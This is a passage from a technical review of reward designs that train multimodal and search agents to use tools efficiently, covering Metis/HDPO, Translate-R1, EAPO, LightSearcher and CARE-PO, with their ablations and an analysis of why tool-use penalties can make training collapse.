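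Metis also beat most other open agents, including Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to inspect images. Part of that lead comes from its newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses HDPO to teach existing agents new tools, notes that DeepEyesV2 uses the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepEyesV2 scored 81.8% on V* Bench, less than Qwen3-VL-8B scored before Metis training. Another agent, SenseNova-MARS-8B, scored 92.2%, slightly more than Metis.

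Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with Metis, although they give this as an example rather than an average. Many of the calls that agents like these make are easy to remove. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), Guo, Yu and colleagues found that 93% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those Thyme solved, could also be solved by the same agent with tools forbidden or by a separate text-only model. In one case, an agent wrote code that only reloaded the original image, then answered a question about a glove.

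An outside test found tool use much higher than 2%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tested Metis on five benchmarks and sorted the problems by how often it could solve them without tools. It used tools in 27% of its responses to easy problems (solved at least four times out of five) and 33% of its responses to hard ones (solved at most once). This result and the 2% figure could both be correct. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a paper on a search agent for questions about images, cautions that the share of questions on which a model uses tools depends heavily on the surrounding software, the tool format and the prompt. Metis's own system prompt includes an instruction to minimize unnecessary tool use.

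The small gap between 27% and 33% is more worrying, because it suggests that Metis is only slightly better than chance at identifying when a tool is needed. Tools also didn't improve its overall accuracy, which was 52.2% with tools available and 52.7% without them.

Beacon, the competing model that Wang, Shi and colleagues trained, used tools far more often, in 77% of its responses to easy problems and 95% to hard ones. Access to tools raised its accuracy by 2.0 points. HDPO can make a model call tools less often, but the model also has to learn to use them well before they are worth calling.

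### Choosing the efficiency weight

Yan and colleagues repeated the training with different weights on the economy loss, where a weight of zero gives standard GRPO. HRBench-8K tests perception in very large images, and MathVista tests math problems that include pictures.

| Efficiency weight | V* Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
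| 0.10 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

A weight of 0.15 gave the best scores on all four benchmarks. Scores fell at 0.20, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the model avoiding tools on hard tasks. That is plausible, but they don't report tool use at each weight or separate scores for easy and hard questions in the ablation. Even at 0.20, the model did better than standard GRPO on each of these benchmarks except V* Bench.

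V* Bench scores also don't show the smooth rise and fall that Yan and colleagues describe, since a weight of 0.10 scored lower than no economy term. The benchmark has 191 questions, so the drop in score between weights of 0.15 and 0.20 amounts to about seven questions. Some of this may be variation between training runs, and picking the best of several weights on the same benchmarks makes that weight look better than it is. The results are stronger evidence for using a small economy term than for setting its weight to 0.15.

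### Where the gain comes from

Averaged over the ablation's benchmarks (these four and an easier version of HRBench), standard GRPO improved on the original model by 2.9 points, and HDPO at 0.15 added another 2.4. The ablation doesn't include supervised training alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 2.9 points came from imitation. It doesn't include a merged reward either, so the 2.4 points show the effect of adding an economy term, but not whether keeping it separate was better than merging it.

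The supervised training could have contributed a lot, because the researchers filtered its examples carefully. They discarded examples whose code failed when run. They also removed questions that the original model could answer eight times out of eight without tools, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to reject examples with pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear. About 27,000 examples remained, according to Accio-Lab's *Metis 8B ColdStart*, the model card for the version with supervised training only. The card gives no scores, but the model is public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

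Related experiments suggest that supervised training matters more for accuracy than the reward does. Wang, Shi and colleagues started from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model, and supervised training raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 52.9% to 56.9%. Standard GRPO then added 0.2 points, and their full method brought the average to 59.0%. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their tool-saving method one at a time. Without supervised training, its F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 32.7, while the number of calls barely changed. Without the efficiency reward, F1 fell only to 51.2, but calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question.

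The same division probably holds for Metis. The ablation's description implies that the standard GRPO run began with the same supervised training. If so, the filtered examples alone did not keep tool use low, and the economy term accounts for most of the reduction.

Liu, Dong and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of separating the advantages, though for response length instead of tool calls. They compared merged and separate advantages, with and without the rule that only correct answers can earn the length reward. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

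| Who can earn the length reward | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Only correct answers | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Separating the scores raised accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 points, and the rule about correct answers raised it by 3.1 or 4.6, depending on whether the other change was also in place. HDPO uses both, so its gains may come as much from the rule as from the separation. On MATH, an easier set of problems, all four versions scored within a point of one another.

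Separating the rewards can also lower accuracy. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated tool tasks. On the hard tasks, a merged reward gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.69 calls per task, while separate advantages gave 76.9% with 0.52. Their economy reward, as they define it, doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so HDPO's rule may prevent this kind of drop. Their own method weakens the economy signal whenever it conflicts with accuracy, so the economy signal can shrink an accuracy advantage but never reverse it. This method reached 84.9% accuracy on the hard tasks with 0.71 calls per task.

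## Penalties that suppress a tool the model needs (Translate-R1)

OTC-PO and HDPO reward sparing tool use only when the answer is correct, so a model gains nothing by giving up. But a model can also be right by luck, so this protection is incomplete. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues at Amazon ran into this problem in *Translate-R1* (June 2026). They let a small model use a translator on its input before answering and tried four penalties for using it. Three of them taught the model to skip translations it needed.

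The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and reasons much better in widely used languages than in rare ones. It could call a translator up to twice per problem, for example to translate the question into English and then its own answer back into the original language. The problems came in 22 natural languages, grouped by roughly how many people use each one online: six high-resource (such as English and French), twelve low-resource (such as Hausa and Quechua) and four very low-resource (such as Ewe and Twi). The researchers also invented two languages, Kivari and Toqal, by replacing every English word with nonsense syllables, so the model could not have seen them before.

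The tasks were math problems, multiple-choice questions, writing to instructions, summarizing and translating. Jayarao and colleagues trained the model with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and generated eight rollouts per problem.

Before training, the model almost never translated. On multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages, it used 1.4% of the translator calls it was allowed and answered 49.3% correctly. After training with the translator and no penalty for using it, the model answered 76.0% correctly. Its score on math in low-resource languages rose from 30.1% to 62.8%.

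But the model also learned to translate what it could already read. On math problems in high-resource languages, it made about 1.75 translator calls per problem and scored 64.3%, the same as the untrained model scored with almost no calls. It often called the translator a second time when the answer was a number or a single letter, which is the same in every language.

### Four ways to charge for the translator

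The flat penalty is an additive penalty of 0.1 per call, and the OTC rule is OTC-PO's multiplicative reward.

The group-relative rule comes from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, where it served to shorten responses. In that version, each response gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to its length relative to the others in its group, and the developer subtracts the group's average weight, so that the adjustments add up to zero. Jayarao and colleagues applied the idea to tool calls and only to correct answers:

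adjusted reward = reward − λ × (call weight − average call weight of the correct rollouts).

λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.1 in the main experiments. The confidence-gated rule applies the same formula only to groups where at least six of the eight rollouts are correct without translating, and applies no penalty to other groups.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with tool use in brackets. Tool use is the number of calls as a percentage of the two allowed, so a model that translated every problem once would be at 50%.

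| Charge | Multiple choice, low-resource | Math, low-resource | Multiple choice, high-resource | Math, high-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.3 (1.4) | 30.1 (7.3) | 82.3 (0.0) | 64.3 (0.7) |
| None | 76.0 (66.2) | 62.8 (92.7) | 82.3 (77.2) | 64.3 (87.7) |
| Flat | 48.7 (1.4) | 51.5 (27.8) | 82.0 (0.3) | 65.7 (1.3) |
| OTC | 50.2 (1.5) | 42.2 (22.8) | 82.7 (0.0) | 66.0 (2.0) |
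| Group-relative, no gate | 51.3 (2.2) | 49.2 (26.8) | 81.3 (0.0) | 67.7 (0.5) |
| Group-relative, gated | 74.5 (47.5) | 61.2 (55.6) | 80.7 (19.7) | 65.3 (26.8) |

On low-resource multiple-choice questions, the three rules without a gate removed nearly all translation and nearly all the benefit of training. A model that Jayarao and colleagues trained without a translator reached 54.0% on these questions. Its prompt was different, so the comparison is rough, but penalizing translator use seems to have left the model no better off than having no translator.

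Models trained without the gate did slightly better on high-resource languages. Their largest lead over the gated model was 2.4 points, or about seven of 300 math problems. On the 600 multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages, the gated model got about 140 to 155 more right than the models without a gate.

Jayarao and colleagues say the gated model keeps the full reward of free translation at 66% of the cost. "Nearly the full reward" would be more accurate, because the model lost about 1.5 points on both low-resource tasks.

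### How a lucky answer becomes a penalty

Suppose seven of eight rollouts translate a Hausa question once and answer it correctly, while the eighth guesses the right letter without translating. With no penalty for translating, all eight would get a reward of 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Under the group-relative rule without a gate, the seven translated answers each get 0.9875 and the guess gets 1.0875. After division by the standard deviation, each translated answer has an advantage of −0.38 and the guess has +2.65, so training discourages translation and strongly encourages guessing. The flat and OTC rules give the same advantages in this group because they also give the translated answers equal scores and the guess a higher one.

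The effect can then compound, because the updated model skips the translator more often and so has more chances to get lucky. If an untranslated attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that a group contains at least one lucky answer is 20% with one such attempt, 49% with three, and 83% with eight. Fewer rollouts use the translator, so the model also has fewer translated successes to learn from. If no rollout in a group uses it, the model can't learn from that group that translating would have helped.

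If the eighth rollout had been wrong, the signs would have flipped, giving it −2.65 and each translated answer +0.38. In this simple case, the penalty favors skipping translation on average only if untranslated attempts succeed more than half the time, so a 20% chance of guessing correctly shouldn't be enough to start the collapse.

The results fit this calculation surprisingly well. The table below orders the math and multiple-choice tasks by how well the model did after training without a translator, and shows tool use under the three rules without a gate.

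| Task | Correct without a translator | Tool use under the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Math, invented languages | 7.0% | 46.0–55.0% |
| Math, low-resource | 28.0% | 22.8–27.8% |
| Math, very low-resource | 42.0% | 16.2–20.8% |
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 54.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Multiple choice, very low-resource | 55.0% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Math, high-resource | 66.3% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Multiple choice, high-resource | 78.8% | 0.0–0.3% |

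The model used the tool less as its unaided success rate rose, and almost never once that rate passed one half. It nearly stopped translating low-resource multiple-choice questions but still translated some low-resource math problems, although translation without a penalty added 27 points on the former and 33 on the latter. Guessing is a more likely reason for the difference than the benefit of translating, because the model has a one-in-four chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer but can rarely guess the answer to a math problem.

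These success rates are averages, though. A score of 54% combines questions the model understood with questions it answered correctly by luck, and a habit of skipping translation learned on the first kind could spread to the second. Either way, the penalty pushes the model to skip translation because some untranslated answers are right, even when many others would be wrong.

Weakening the penalty didn't help. Jayarao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.05 to 0.3 with the ungated rules, and tool use fell to the same low level each time. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains this too, since it cancels λ when every rollout in a group is correct.

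### What the gate changes

A single lucky answer is not enough to satisfy the gate. The table shows how often the model would succeed in at least one, four or six of eight attempts without translating.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | At least 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 64% | 14% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

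With a threshold of six, the penalty almost never applies to a question the model gets right 20% of the time, and almost always applies to one it gets right 90% of the time. The rule can be applied without identifying the question's language.

A threshold of four is much less selective than six at a 50% chance of success. As a result, tool use on low-resource math was 38% with a threshold of four and 58% with six at the same point in training. Jayarao and colleagues say the method needs no hand-set thresholds, but they chose this one by comparing two values and raised it to seven for a larger model.

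The table also simplifies what happens in training. A real group has eight rollouts, including those that translate, so at least six of the eight must both skip the translator and be correct. If the model can answer a question without translation 90% of the time but translates in half of its rollouts, only about 9% of groups reach the threshold. If it translates in nine out of ten, practically none do. The gate can therefore stop unnecessary translation from spreading in a model that rarely translates, as Qwen3-4B did at the start, but it would do little for one that already translates everything.

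This may be why the gated model still translated some high-resource problems. It made about 0.5 calls per high-resource math problem, while the rules without a gate reduced this to nearly zero without lowering accuracy.

On low-resource languages, much of the saving probably came from dropping the useless second call. The model made 1.85 calls per math problem with free translation and 1.11 with the gate. On multiple-choice questions, the average fell from 1.32 to 0.95. Summaries in these languages do need two calls, one to translate the article into English and one to translate the summary back, and the gated model still made about 1.8.

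### Larger models, new languages and the translator

Jayarao and colleagues repeated the free and gated training with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. On low-resource multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 79.8% with free translation to 77.7% with the gate, while tool use fell from 81.2% to 52.8%. On high-resource questions, tool use fell from 58.5% to 9.8%, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. They didn't train an 8B model with the ungated rules, so these runs don't show whether a larger model would collapse in the same way.

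The 4B models behaved much the same in nine languages absent from training. On multiple-choice questions in six low-resource ones, including Igbo and Maori, the gated model scored 73.7%, against 75.7% for free translation, 47.0% for OTC and 44.7% for the flat penalty. The gated model trailed free translation by more on math, scoring 58.0% to its 64.0%.

The translator is the least realistic part of the experiment. It was Qwen3.5-122B, which has thirty times as many parameters as the model calling it and could presumably have answered many of the questions itself. Jayarao and colleagues wanted to study the decision to translate without the effects of bad translations, and they expect a real product to use a small specialized translator. But they also report that no compact translator handled all 22 languages well, and that the ones they tried produced nearly unusable text in Bambara, Ewe and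 Twi. A suitable small translator may therefore not exist yet for the languages that need translation most.

The same 122B model also translated most of the test questions out of English, so the tool was often translating its own output back into English. Results on MGSM, a set of math problems that other researchers built, suggest that the benefit of translation doesn't depend on this overlap. In Swahili and Telugu, the two languages in which the untrained model did worst, translation with no penalty raised its score from 51.4% to 86.2%. The gated model scored 83.2%, compared with 65.4% for the model trained with a flat penalty and 61.6% for the one trained with OTC.

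### Measuring whether translation helps

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B to make the same choice, but they measured the need for translation directly. For each training problem, they sampled four answers to the original text and four with an English translation supplied. They labelled translation useful if it raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. A correct answer without the translator earned a reward of 1. A correct answer with it earned 1.1 if translation was labelled useful and 0.9 if it wasn't. Wrong answers earned nothing.

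A lucky answer is less likely to change the label here. If all four translated attempts succeed, at least three of the four untranslated attempts must also succeed to change it. If each has a 20% chance of success, that happens less than 3% of the time. Four attempts are still a small sample, as Kang and Kim acknowledge, and generating eight extra answers per problem adds computation to training.

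Translate-R1 also tested a fixed penalty of 0.1 on every correct answer that used the translator. After supervised training, the model averaged 50.5% on four sets of math and science questions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.1% with no penalty and to 54.4% with the penalty that depended on need, but with the fixed penalty the average was 50.3%. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, whose results differed little. The fixed penalty therefore erased the gain from reinforcement learning, even though it never applied to a wrong answer.

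Kang and Kim's final model translated about a fifth of the questions and cost $0.00178 per question, including the fees for GPT-4.1 as translator. Translating every question cost $0.00385 per question. The untrained model cost $0.00191 without a translator because it reasoned at greater length. The saving from shorter reasoning would not be visible from the number of translator calls.

Another option is to have a separate model judge each call. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool, and subtracts up to 0.5 for unnecessary calls. Luck doesn't affect this judgment, but the judgment also doesn't account for the abilities of the model in training. For example, a competent model might read Hausa well enough to answer without a translation, while a 4-billion-parameter model would still need one.

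### Forced attempts without tools (EAPO)

If a model always uses its tools, the gate has no tool-free attempts to count. EAPO, Chen and colleagues' method for relaxing the tool-use penalty on difficult questions, avoids this by requiring some attempts without tools. The prompt for these attempts forbids tools, and the software blocks any tool calls the model makes anyway.

However, EAPO estimates difficulty from all the rollouts, with and without tools, so a question can look easy only because the tool makes it easy. Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts each search once and succeed, while the two without tools each have a 20% chance of success. If both fail, every correct answer used one search, and none is penalized. If one succeeds, which happens in about a third of such groups, the fewest searches in a correct answer drops to zero. Because almost every rollout succeeded, the penalty then applies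 nearly in full. With EAPO's settings, each of the 14 answers that used search loses 59% of its reward, whereas the Translate-R1 gate would not penalize them.

Chen and colleagues' results show no sign of a collapse. Besides the savings on the 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO cut searches on knowledge questions from GRPO's 2.54 to 2.01 with a 3B model and from 3.04 to 2.11 with Llama 3.1 8B, while F1 rose by 6.6 and 3.5 points respectively. However, the untrained 7B model averaged an F1 of only 12.2 on these questions without search, so there were few lucky answers to drive the feedback loop.

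EAPO had less effect where tools were plainly unnecessary. The 7B model could already solve most of the grade-school math problems without tools, but after EAPO it still made 1.01 calls per problem, barely fewer than with GRPO. One possible reason is that the rollouts without tools had their own prompt, so the model may have learned to do without tools when the prompt forbids them rather than to recognize when they aren't needed.

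### A recorded minimum (LightSearcher)

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, estimate need as OTC-PO does, from the fewest searches in any earlier correct run on the same question. They count a run as correct if its F1 is at least 0.8, and it then earns

0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × searches above the minimum).

A perfect answer earns 1.0 at the recorded minimum, 0.74 with one extra search and 0.61 with two.

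As with OTC-PO, a single lucky answer without a search permanently sets a question's minimum to zero. Lan and colleagues trained for ten epochs with 12 rollouts per question, so each question gets about 120 runs. If 2% of those runs produced a correct answer without a search, the minimum would reach zero on 91% of questions.

LightSearcher combines this penalty with written guidelines. Every five training steps, a language model writes them by comparing good and bad runs, and LightSearcher adds them to the training prompt with an example of a successful run. The complete system was about as accurate as ReSearch, a comparable search agent trained without such a penalty, but it made 39.6% fewer searches, took 48.6% less time and used 21.2% fewer tokens.

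Tests on 1,000 HotpotQA questions separate the charge from the advice.

| Training | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Charge only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Advice and examples only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Charge, advice and examples | 54.1 | 1.62 |

By itself, the penalty halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by two points. The model then made only about one search per question, although HotpotQA questions require combining facts. With the advice in the prompt, the same penalty cut fewer searches but lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. Some of the advice was to search for specific details after identifying the subject of a question. This may have kept useful searches in the rollouts long enough for training to reinforce them.

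The complete LightSearcher system may still search too little on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain together at least two facts, it averaged 1.34 searches when it was right and 1.26 when it was wrong. ReSearch searched more when it was wrong (2.39) than when it was right (2.23). Lan and colleagues interpret LightSearcher's lower figure for wrong answers as restraint on questions the model was unlikely to solve. But LightSearcher was also slightly less accurate than ReSearch on this set, so it may have needed some of the searches it skipped.

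## Pricing calls against a fixed budget and the evidence gathered (CARE-PO)

OTC-PO and LightSearcher take their standard for tool use from the model's own rollouts, so a lucky guess can lower it for the rest of training. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) sets a fixed standard before training begins. Its method, Controllable Anchored Relative Efficiency Policy Optimization, gives every training task a budget of calls and penalizes a rollout for failing to find evidence it should have found.

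### Three kinds of waste

Ye and colleagues first looked for wasted tool calls in 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that take several steps and several tools. The agents were two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, which had not yet been trained to use tools sparingly. A third model judged the runs and marked every call that the agent could have skipped or merged with a neighbouring one.

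The judge found at least one removable call in 183 runs (82.8%), and those runs averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Across all runs, it marked 68.0% of calls as removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs compared with 85.7% for the smaller one.

The waste came in three forms. Uninformative calls return nothing new that is relevant to the task, as when an agent confirms a fact it has already established or splits one search into three. Repeated calls closely match an earlier call and return the same result. Evidence gaps occur when a call returns a useful clue that the agent doesn't follow. In one run, six different calls returned the link to a useful World Bank table, but the agent never opened it and reached its limit of 20 calls without answering.

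| Form of waste | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative calls | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | 41.5% | 73.7% |

A penalty per call fully accounts for only uninformative calls, which are the most common problem and the least harmful. It penalizes a repeated call the same as a useful one, although agents that repeat calls will often loop until they hit the limit. It misses evidence gaps because it can't penalize a call the agent didn't make. However, the error rates don't prove that repeats and gaps cause wrong answers, because an agent that is already struggling is more likely to repeat itself.

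In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured waste by asking an agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to image-analysis tools. This method didn't need a judge to decide which calls were necessary. A call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time and made a correct answer wrong 9.9% of the time. The other 78.3% of calls did not immediately change whether the answer was correct, although some may have helped later. To reduce waste, they added a small classifier outside the agent that decides whether to run each proposed call. It cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and token use by about a third, with average accuracy roughly unchanged.

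### Setting the budget

CARE-PO's budgets come from recorded solutions in MiroVerse, a public collection of research runs. A judge model cuts each successful solution down to its essential steps. The number of steps left is the task's reference budget, and the facts those steps retrieved form an evidence checklist. A second prompt is then used to check whether the shortened solution is coherent. If it isn't, the budget is sent back for correction.

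Ye and colleagues kept only tasks whose recorded solution used at least twice the budgeted number of calls, so that there were always calls to save. They trained on 300 of these tasks, with budgets of three to five calls and two or three facts on each checklist. The recorded solutions averaged 10.5 calls.

A reference budget is therefore one model's estimate of what a task takes, and it exists only for tasks that some agent has already solved. Unlike OTC-PO, CARE-PO uses the same standard for every model, so it doesn't adjust for what each model already knows, but the standard can't drift.

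### The reward

A correct rollout earns

1 + λ × tanh(γ × (1 − *u*)).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Ye and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the reward for a correct answer stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A larger γ makes the reward change more steeply around the budget. The cost *u* is

*u* = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the checklist never found.

Repeated calls are added again, so each one counts twice. A call is a repeat if it uses the same tool with exactly the same arguments as an earlier one. The table gives the reward for correct answers to a task with a budget of 4 and γ = 1.

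| Rollout | Cost *u* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Four useful calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| No calls, lucky answer | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Eight different calls, all the evidence | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Eight calls including two repeats, all the evidence | 2.5 | 0.55 |

The lucky answer saved four calls but found none of the evidence. These two effects on the reward cancel out, so it earns no more than a rollout that used its whole call budget on research. Under Translate-R1's ungated penalties, a guess like this scored higher.

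The protection fails if the researched rollouts go over budget. Suppose seven rollouts each gather all the evidence in five calls and the eighth guesses correctly. The seven each receive a reward of 0.88 and the guess receives 1.00, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same as in the Translate-R1 example. If the judge had set the budget at 6, the five-call rollouts would have received 1.08 and the guess would have had the lowest reward. An error in the budget can therefore reverse the direction of the pressure when one rollout found less evidence than the others. Ye and colleagues say that such an error changes only the strength of the pressure, but that holds only between rollouts that found the same evidence.

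A wrong answer can also receive a reward, equal to the efficiency factor multiplied by the share of the checklist found and by a constant of at most 0.30. A failed rollout that did the research therefore scores higher than one that gave up immediately, which scores zero. The reward for a wrong answer can't exceed 0.45, so it is always lower than the reward for a correct one.

A fact on the checklist counts as found if it appears in any tool result, even if the model doesn't use it. An agent that retrieves the decisive fact but overlooks it is therefore not penalized for missing evidence.

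### Effort tags

OTC-PO produces one balance between calls and accuracy, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. CARE-PO trains one model to support two balances, and the user chooses between them with a tag in the prompt. With the low-effort tag, the model should stop as soon as it has enough evidence, while with the high-effort tag it may make extra calls that could fill a gap or increase confidence.

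The reward depends on the effort tag. γ is 1.5 for low effort and about 0.67 for high effort, so near the budget the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the low tag as under the high tag. A rollout that makes eight different calls on a four-call task scores 0.55 under low effort and 0.71 under high effort. The reward also gives more credit under high effort for evidence gathered in a failed attempt. During training, each rollout is tagged at random (40% low, 40% high and 20% none), so a single group mixes all three.

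### Results on GAIA

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes to use web search, a page reader, a Python interpreter and a file reader, with at most 20 calls per task. They tested each model three times on 165 GAIA questions. The table gives the average success rate, with calls per question in brackets.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% (8.27) | 40.2% (8.26) | 51.3% (10.66) |
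| OTC-PO | 28.1% (4.14) | 40.6% (5.01) | 52.1% (5.57) |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 57.4% (5.20) |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% (7.60) | 43.8% (4.44) | 54.7% (6.12) |

In five of its six results, CARE-PO raised success and reduced calls compared with the untrained model. The largest gain in success, 6.1 points at 27B, amounts to about ten questions. In the sixth result, at 9B with low effort, success was practically unchanged and calls fell by 58.6%. The amount of text this model processed, counting every rereading, fell by 67%.

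The tags changed the number of calls at all three model sizes, but on these questions the extra calls improved accuracy only at 9B. At 4B, high effort used 2.6 more calls per question with the same success rate. At 27B, it used about one more and did worse.

The comparison with OTC-PO uses a version that Ye and colleagues wrote from the published description, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Even so, their version of OTC-PO cut calls by 39% to 50% on GAIA without lowering success at any model size. The three test runs per model measure only variation in testing, which comes partly from live web search, so they don't show how much results would differ if the models were trained again.

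### Which calls disappeared

More than half (58.5%) of the 9B model's saving in calls at low effort came from runs that would have used all 20 calls. The share of runs that hit this limit fell from 15.6% before training to 1.4% after. Nearly all of the runs that hit it before training ended in a wrong answer, which largely explains how calls could fall so far without hurting accuracy. But calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

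The low-effort model still adjusted its effort to the question, but much less than the untrained model did. When the untrained model made ten more calls on one question than on another, the low-effort model made about two more.

The judge also labelled every call the 9B model made before and after training. Of the calls that training removed under low effort, 58% were repeats, 20% were uninformative and 21% were necessary. The total fell by 4.84 calls per question, so training removed about one necessary call per question, roughly a third of the 3.2 or so that the untrained model made.

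Some of these losses may be harmless, because a model that finds a shorter route needs fewer steps. The labels are also uncertain. The judge marked as removable 99.8% of the calls that a mechanical test identified as near-duplicates, but this doesn't measure how well the judge recognizes necessary calls.

### Losses on shorter questions

At 9B, the trained model was less accurate than the untrained model at both effort settings on each of four other sets of questions, most of which require combining two facts. The loss of necessary calls may explain the drop. On 2WikiMultihopQA, success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort. On Bamboogle, the low-effort model made only one call for every two questions and got about 43% right, compared with more than 60% for the untrained model.

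OTC-PO did better here, reaching 70.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA. At 9B, it had the best balance of success and calls on all four sets, as measured by a combined score Ye and colleagues use.

At the other two sizes, OTC-PO was the method that cut too many calls. On HotpotQA, the 4B model answered 45.2% of the questions before training, using an average of 2.89 calls per question. It answered 44.8% with 1.25 calls after low-effort CARE-PO training, and 30.6% with 0.77 calls after OTC-PO training. At 27B, neither CARE-PO setting differed significantly from the untrained model on any of the four sets.

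Ye and colleagues point out that two-step questions involve few unnecessary calls to remove. Their choice of training tasks may have made the problem worse. Every recorded solution had at least seven calls, twice the budget or more, so the model never practised on a task where a typical solution already used few calls. The 9B model also cut its calls the most. With low effort, it made 23% as many calls on these sets as before training, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model.

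### What the ablations cover

Ye and colleagues tested whether the effort tags needed different prices by training another 9B model with the same tags but a single price. On GAIA, its success rate was 39.2% with 4.07 calls under low effort and 40.6% with 4.91 calls under high effort. The model trained with separate prices made fewer calls under both tags, and its success rate under high effort was 3.2 points higher, a difference of about five questions.

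The tags reduced calls much less without training. Adding the low-effort tag to the untrained model's prompt cut 1.25 calls per question and lowered success by 3.2 points. With the trained model, the tag cut 4.84 calls and lowered success by 0.4 points.

Removing the penalty for failing to find evidence unexpectedly made the model search more. Under low effort, calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question, and the whole increase came from questions the model got wrong. Success barely changed (39.6% without the penalty and 39.8% with it). At this size and setting, the penalty prevented some fruitless searching but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

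CARE-PO sets a fixed budget, doubles the penalty for repeated calls and adds a recorded solution to each training group. OTC-PO does none of these, so its results can't show which matters most.

### A model that stopped calling tools

The 27B model trained with OTC-PO almost stopped calling tools after step 300 of 500, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout. Ye and colleagues then trained it for 1,000 steps, and it again made no calls by the end, while its success on the training tasks fell. The OTC-PO results for 27B come from a copy of the model saved before this collapse.

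Giving up earns nothing under OTC-PO, but correct answers without calls still earn the most, so the feedback loop seen in Translate-R1 can set in here too. Once every rollout in a group fails without making a call, nothing in the rewards pushes the model back towards its tools. (Tool use can also shrink without any efficiency term, because of how training assigns credit to individual steps.)

CARE-PO adds the task's recorded solution to the model's eight rollouts as a ninth, so that every group includes an example of tool use. Suppose all eight rollouts make no calls and fail, while the recorded solution finds all the evidence in ten different calls on a budget of 4. The rollouts score 0 and the recorded solution scores 0.55, which gives an advantage of −0.35 for each rollout and +2.83 for the recorded solution. Training therefore moves the model back towards using tools.

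When the model is doing well, the recorded solution is usually the most wasteful member of the group and scores below average. Ye and colleagues replace its negative advantage with zero, so training ignores it. It still lowers the group's average score, which lessens the problem with lucky guesses. In the earlier example, where seven rollouts went one call over budget, adding this recorded solution raises their advantage from −0.38 to +0.20, though the guess still gets +1.26.

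With CARE-PO, the 27B model settled at about three calls per rollout over 1,000 steps, and fewer than 1% of its rollouts made no calls. The smaller models also avoided collapse, as they had with OTC-PO.

The learning rate, rather than model size, may help explain why only the 27B model collapsed under OTC-PO. Ye and colleagues trained it with a rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.000006 for the smaller models, so each update could change it more. The rate can't be the whole explanation, because CARE-PO used the same rate at 27B without collapsing. Still, OTC-PO might not have collapsed with smaller updates.

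### Telling a model its budget

A developer can also state a budget in the prompt, which requires no training. When Ye and colleagues tried this with the untrained 9B model on GAIA, success fell from 40.2% to 35.4% and calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50 per question. The original prompt already asked the model to use tools sparingly, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a numerical budget to that request.

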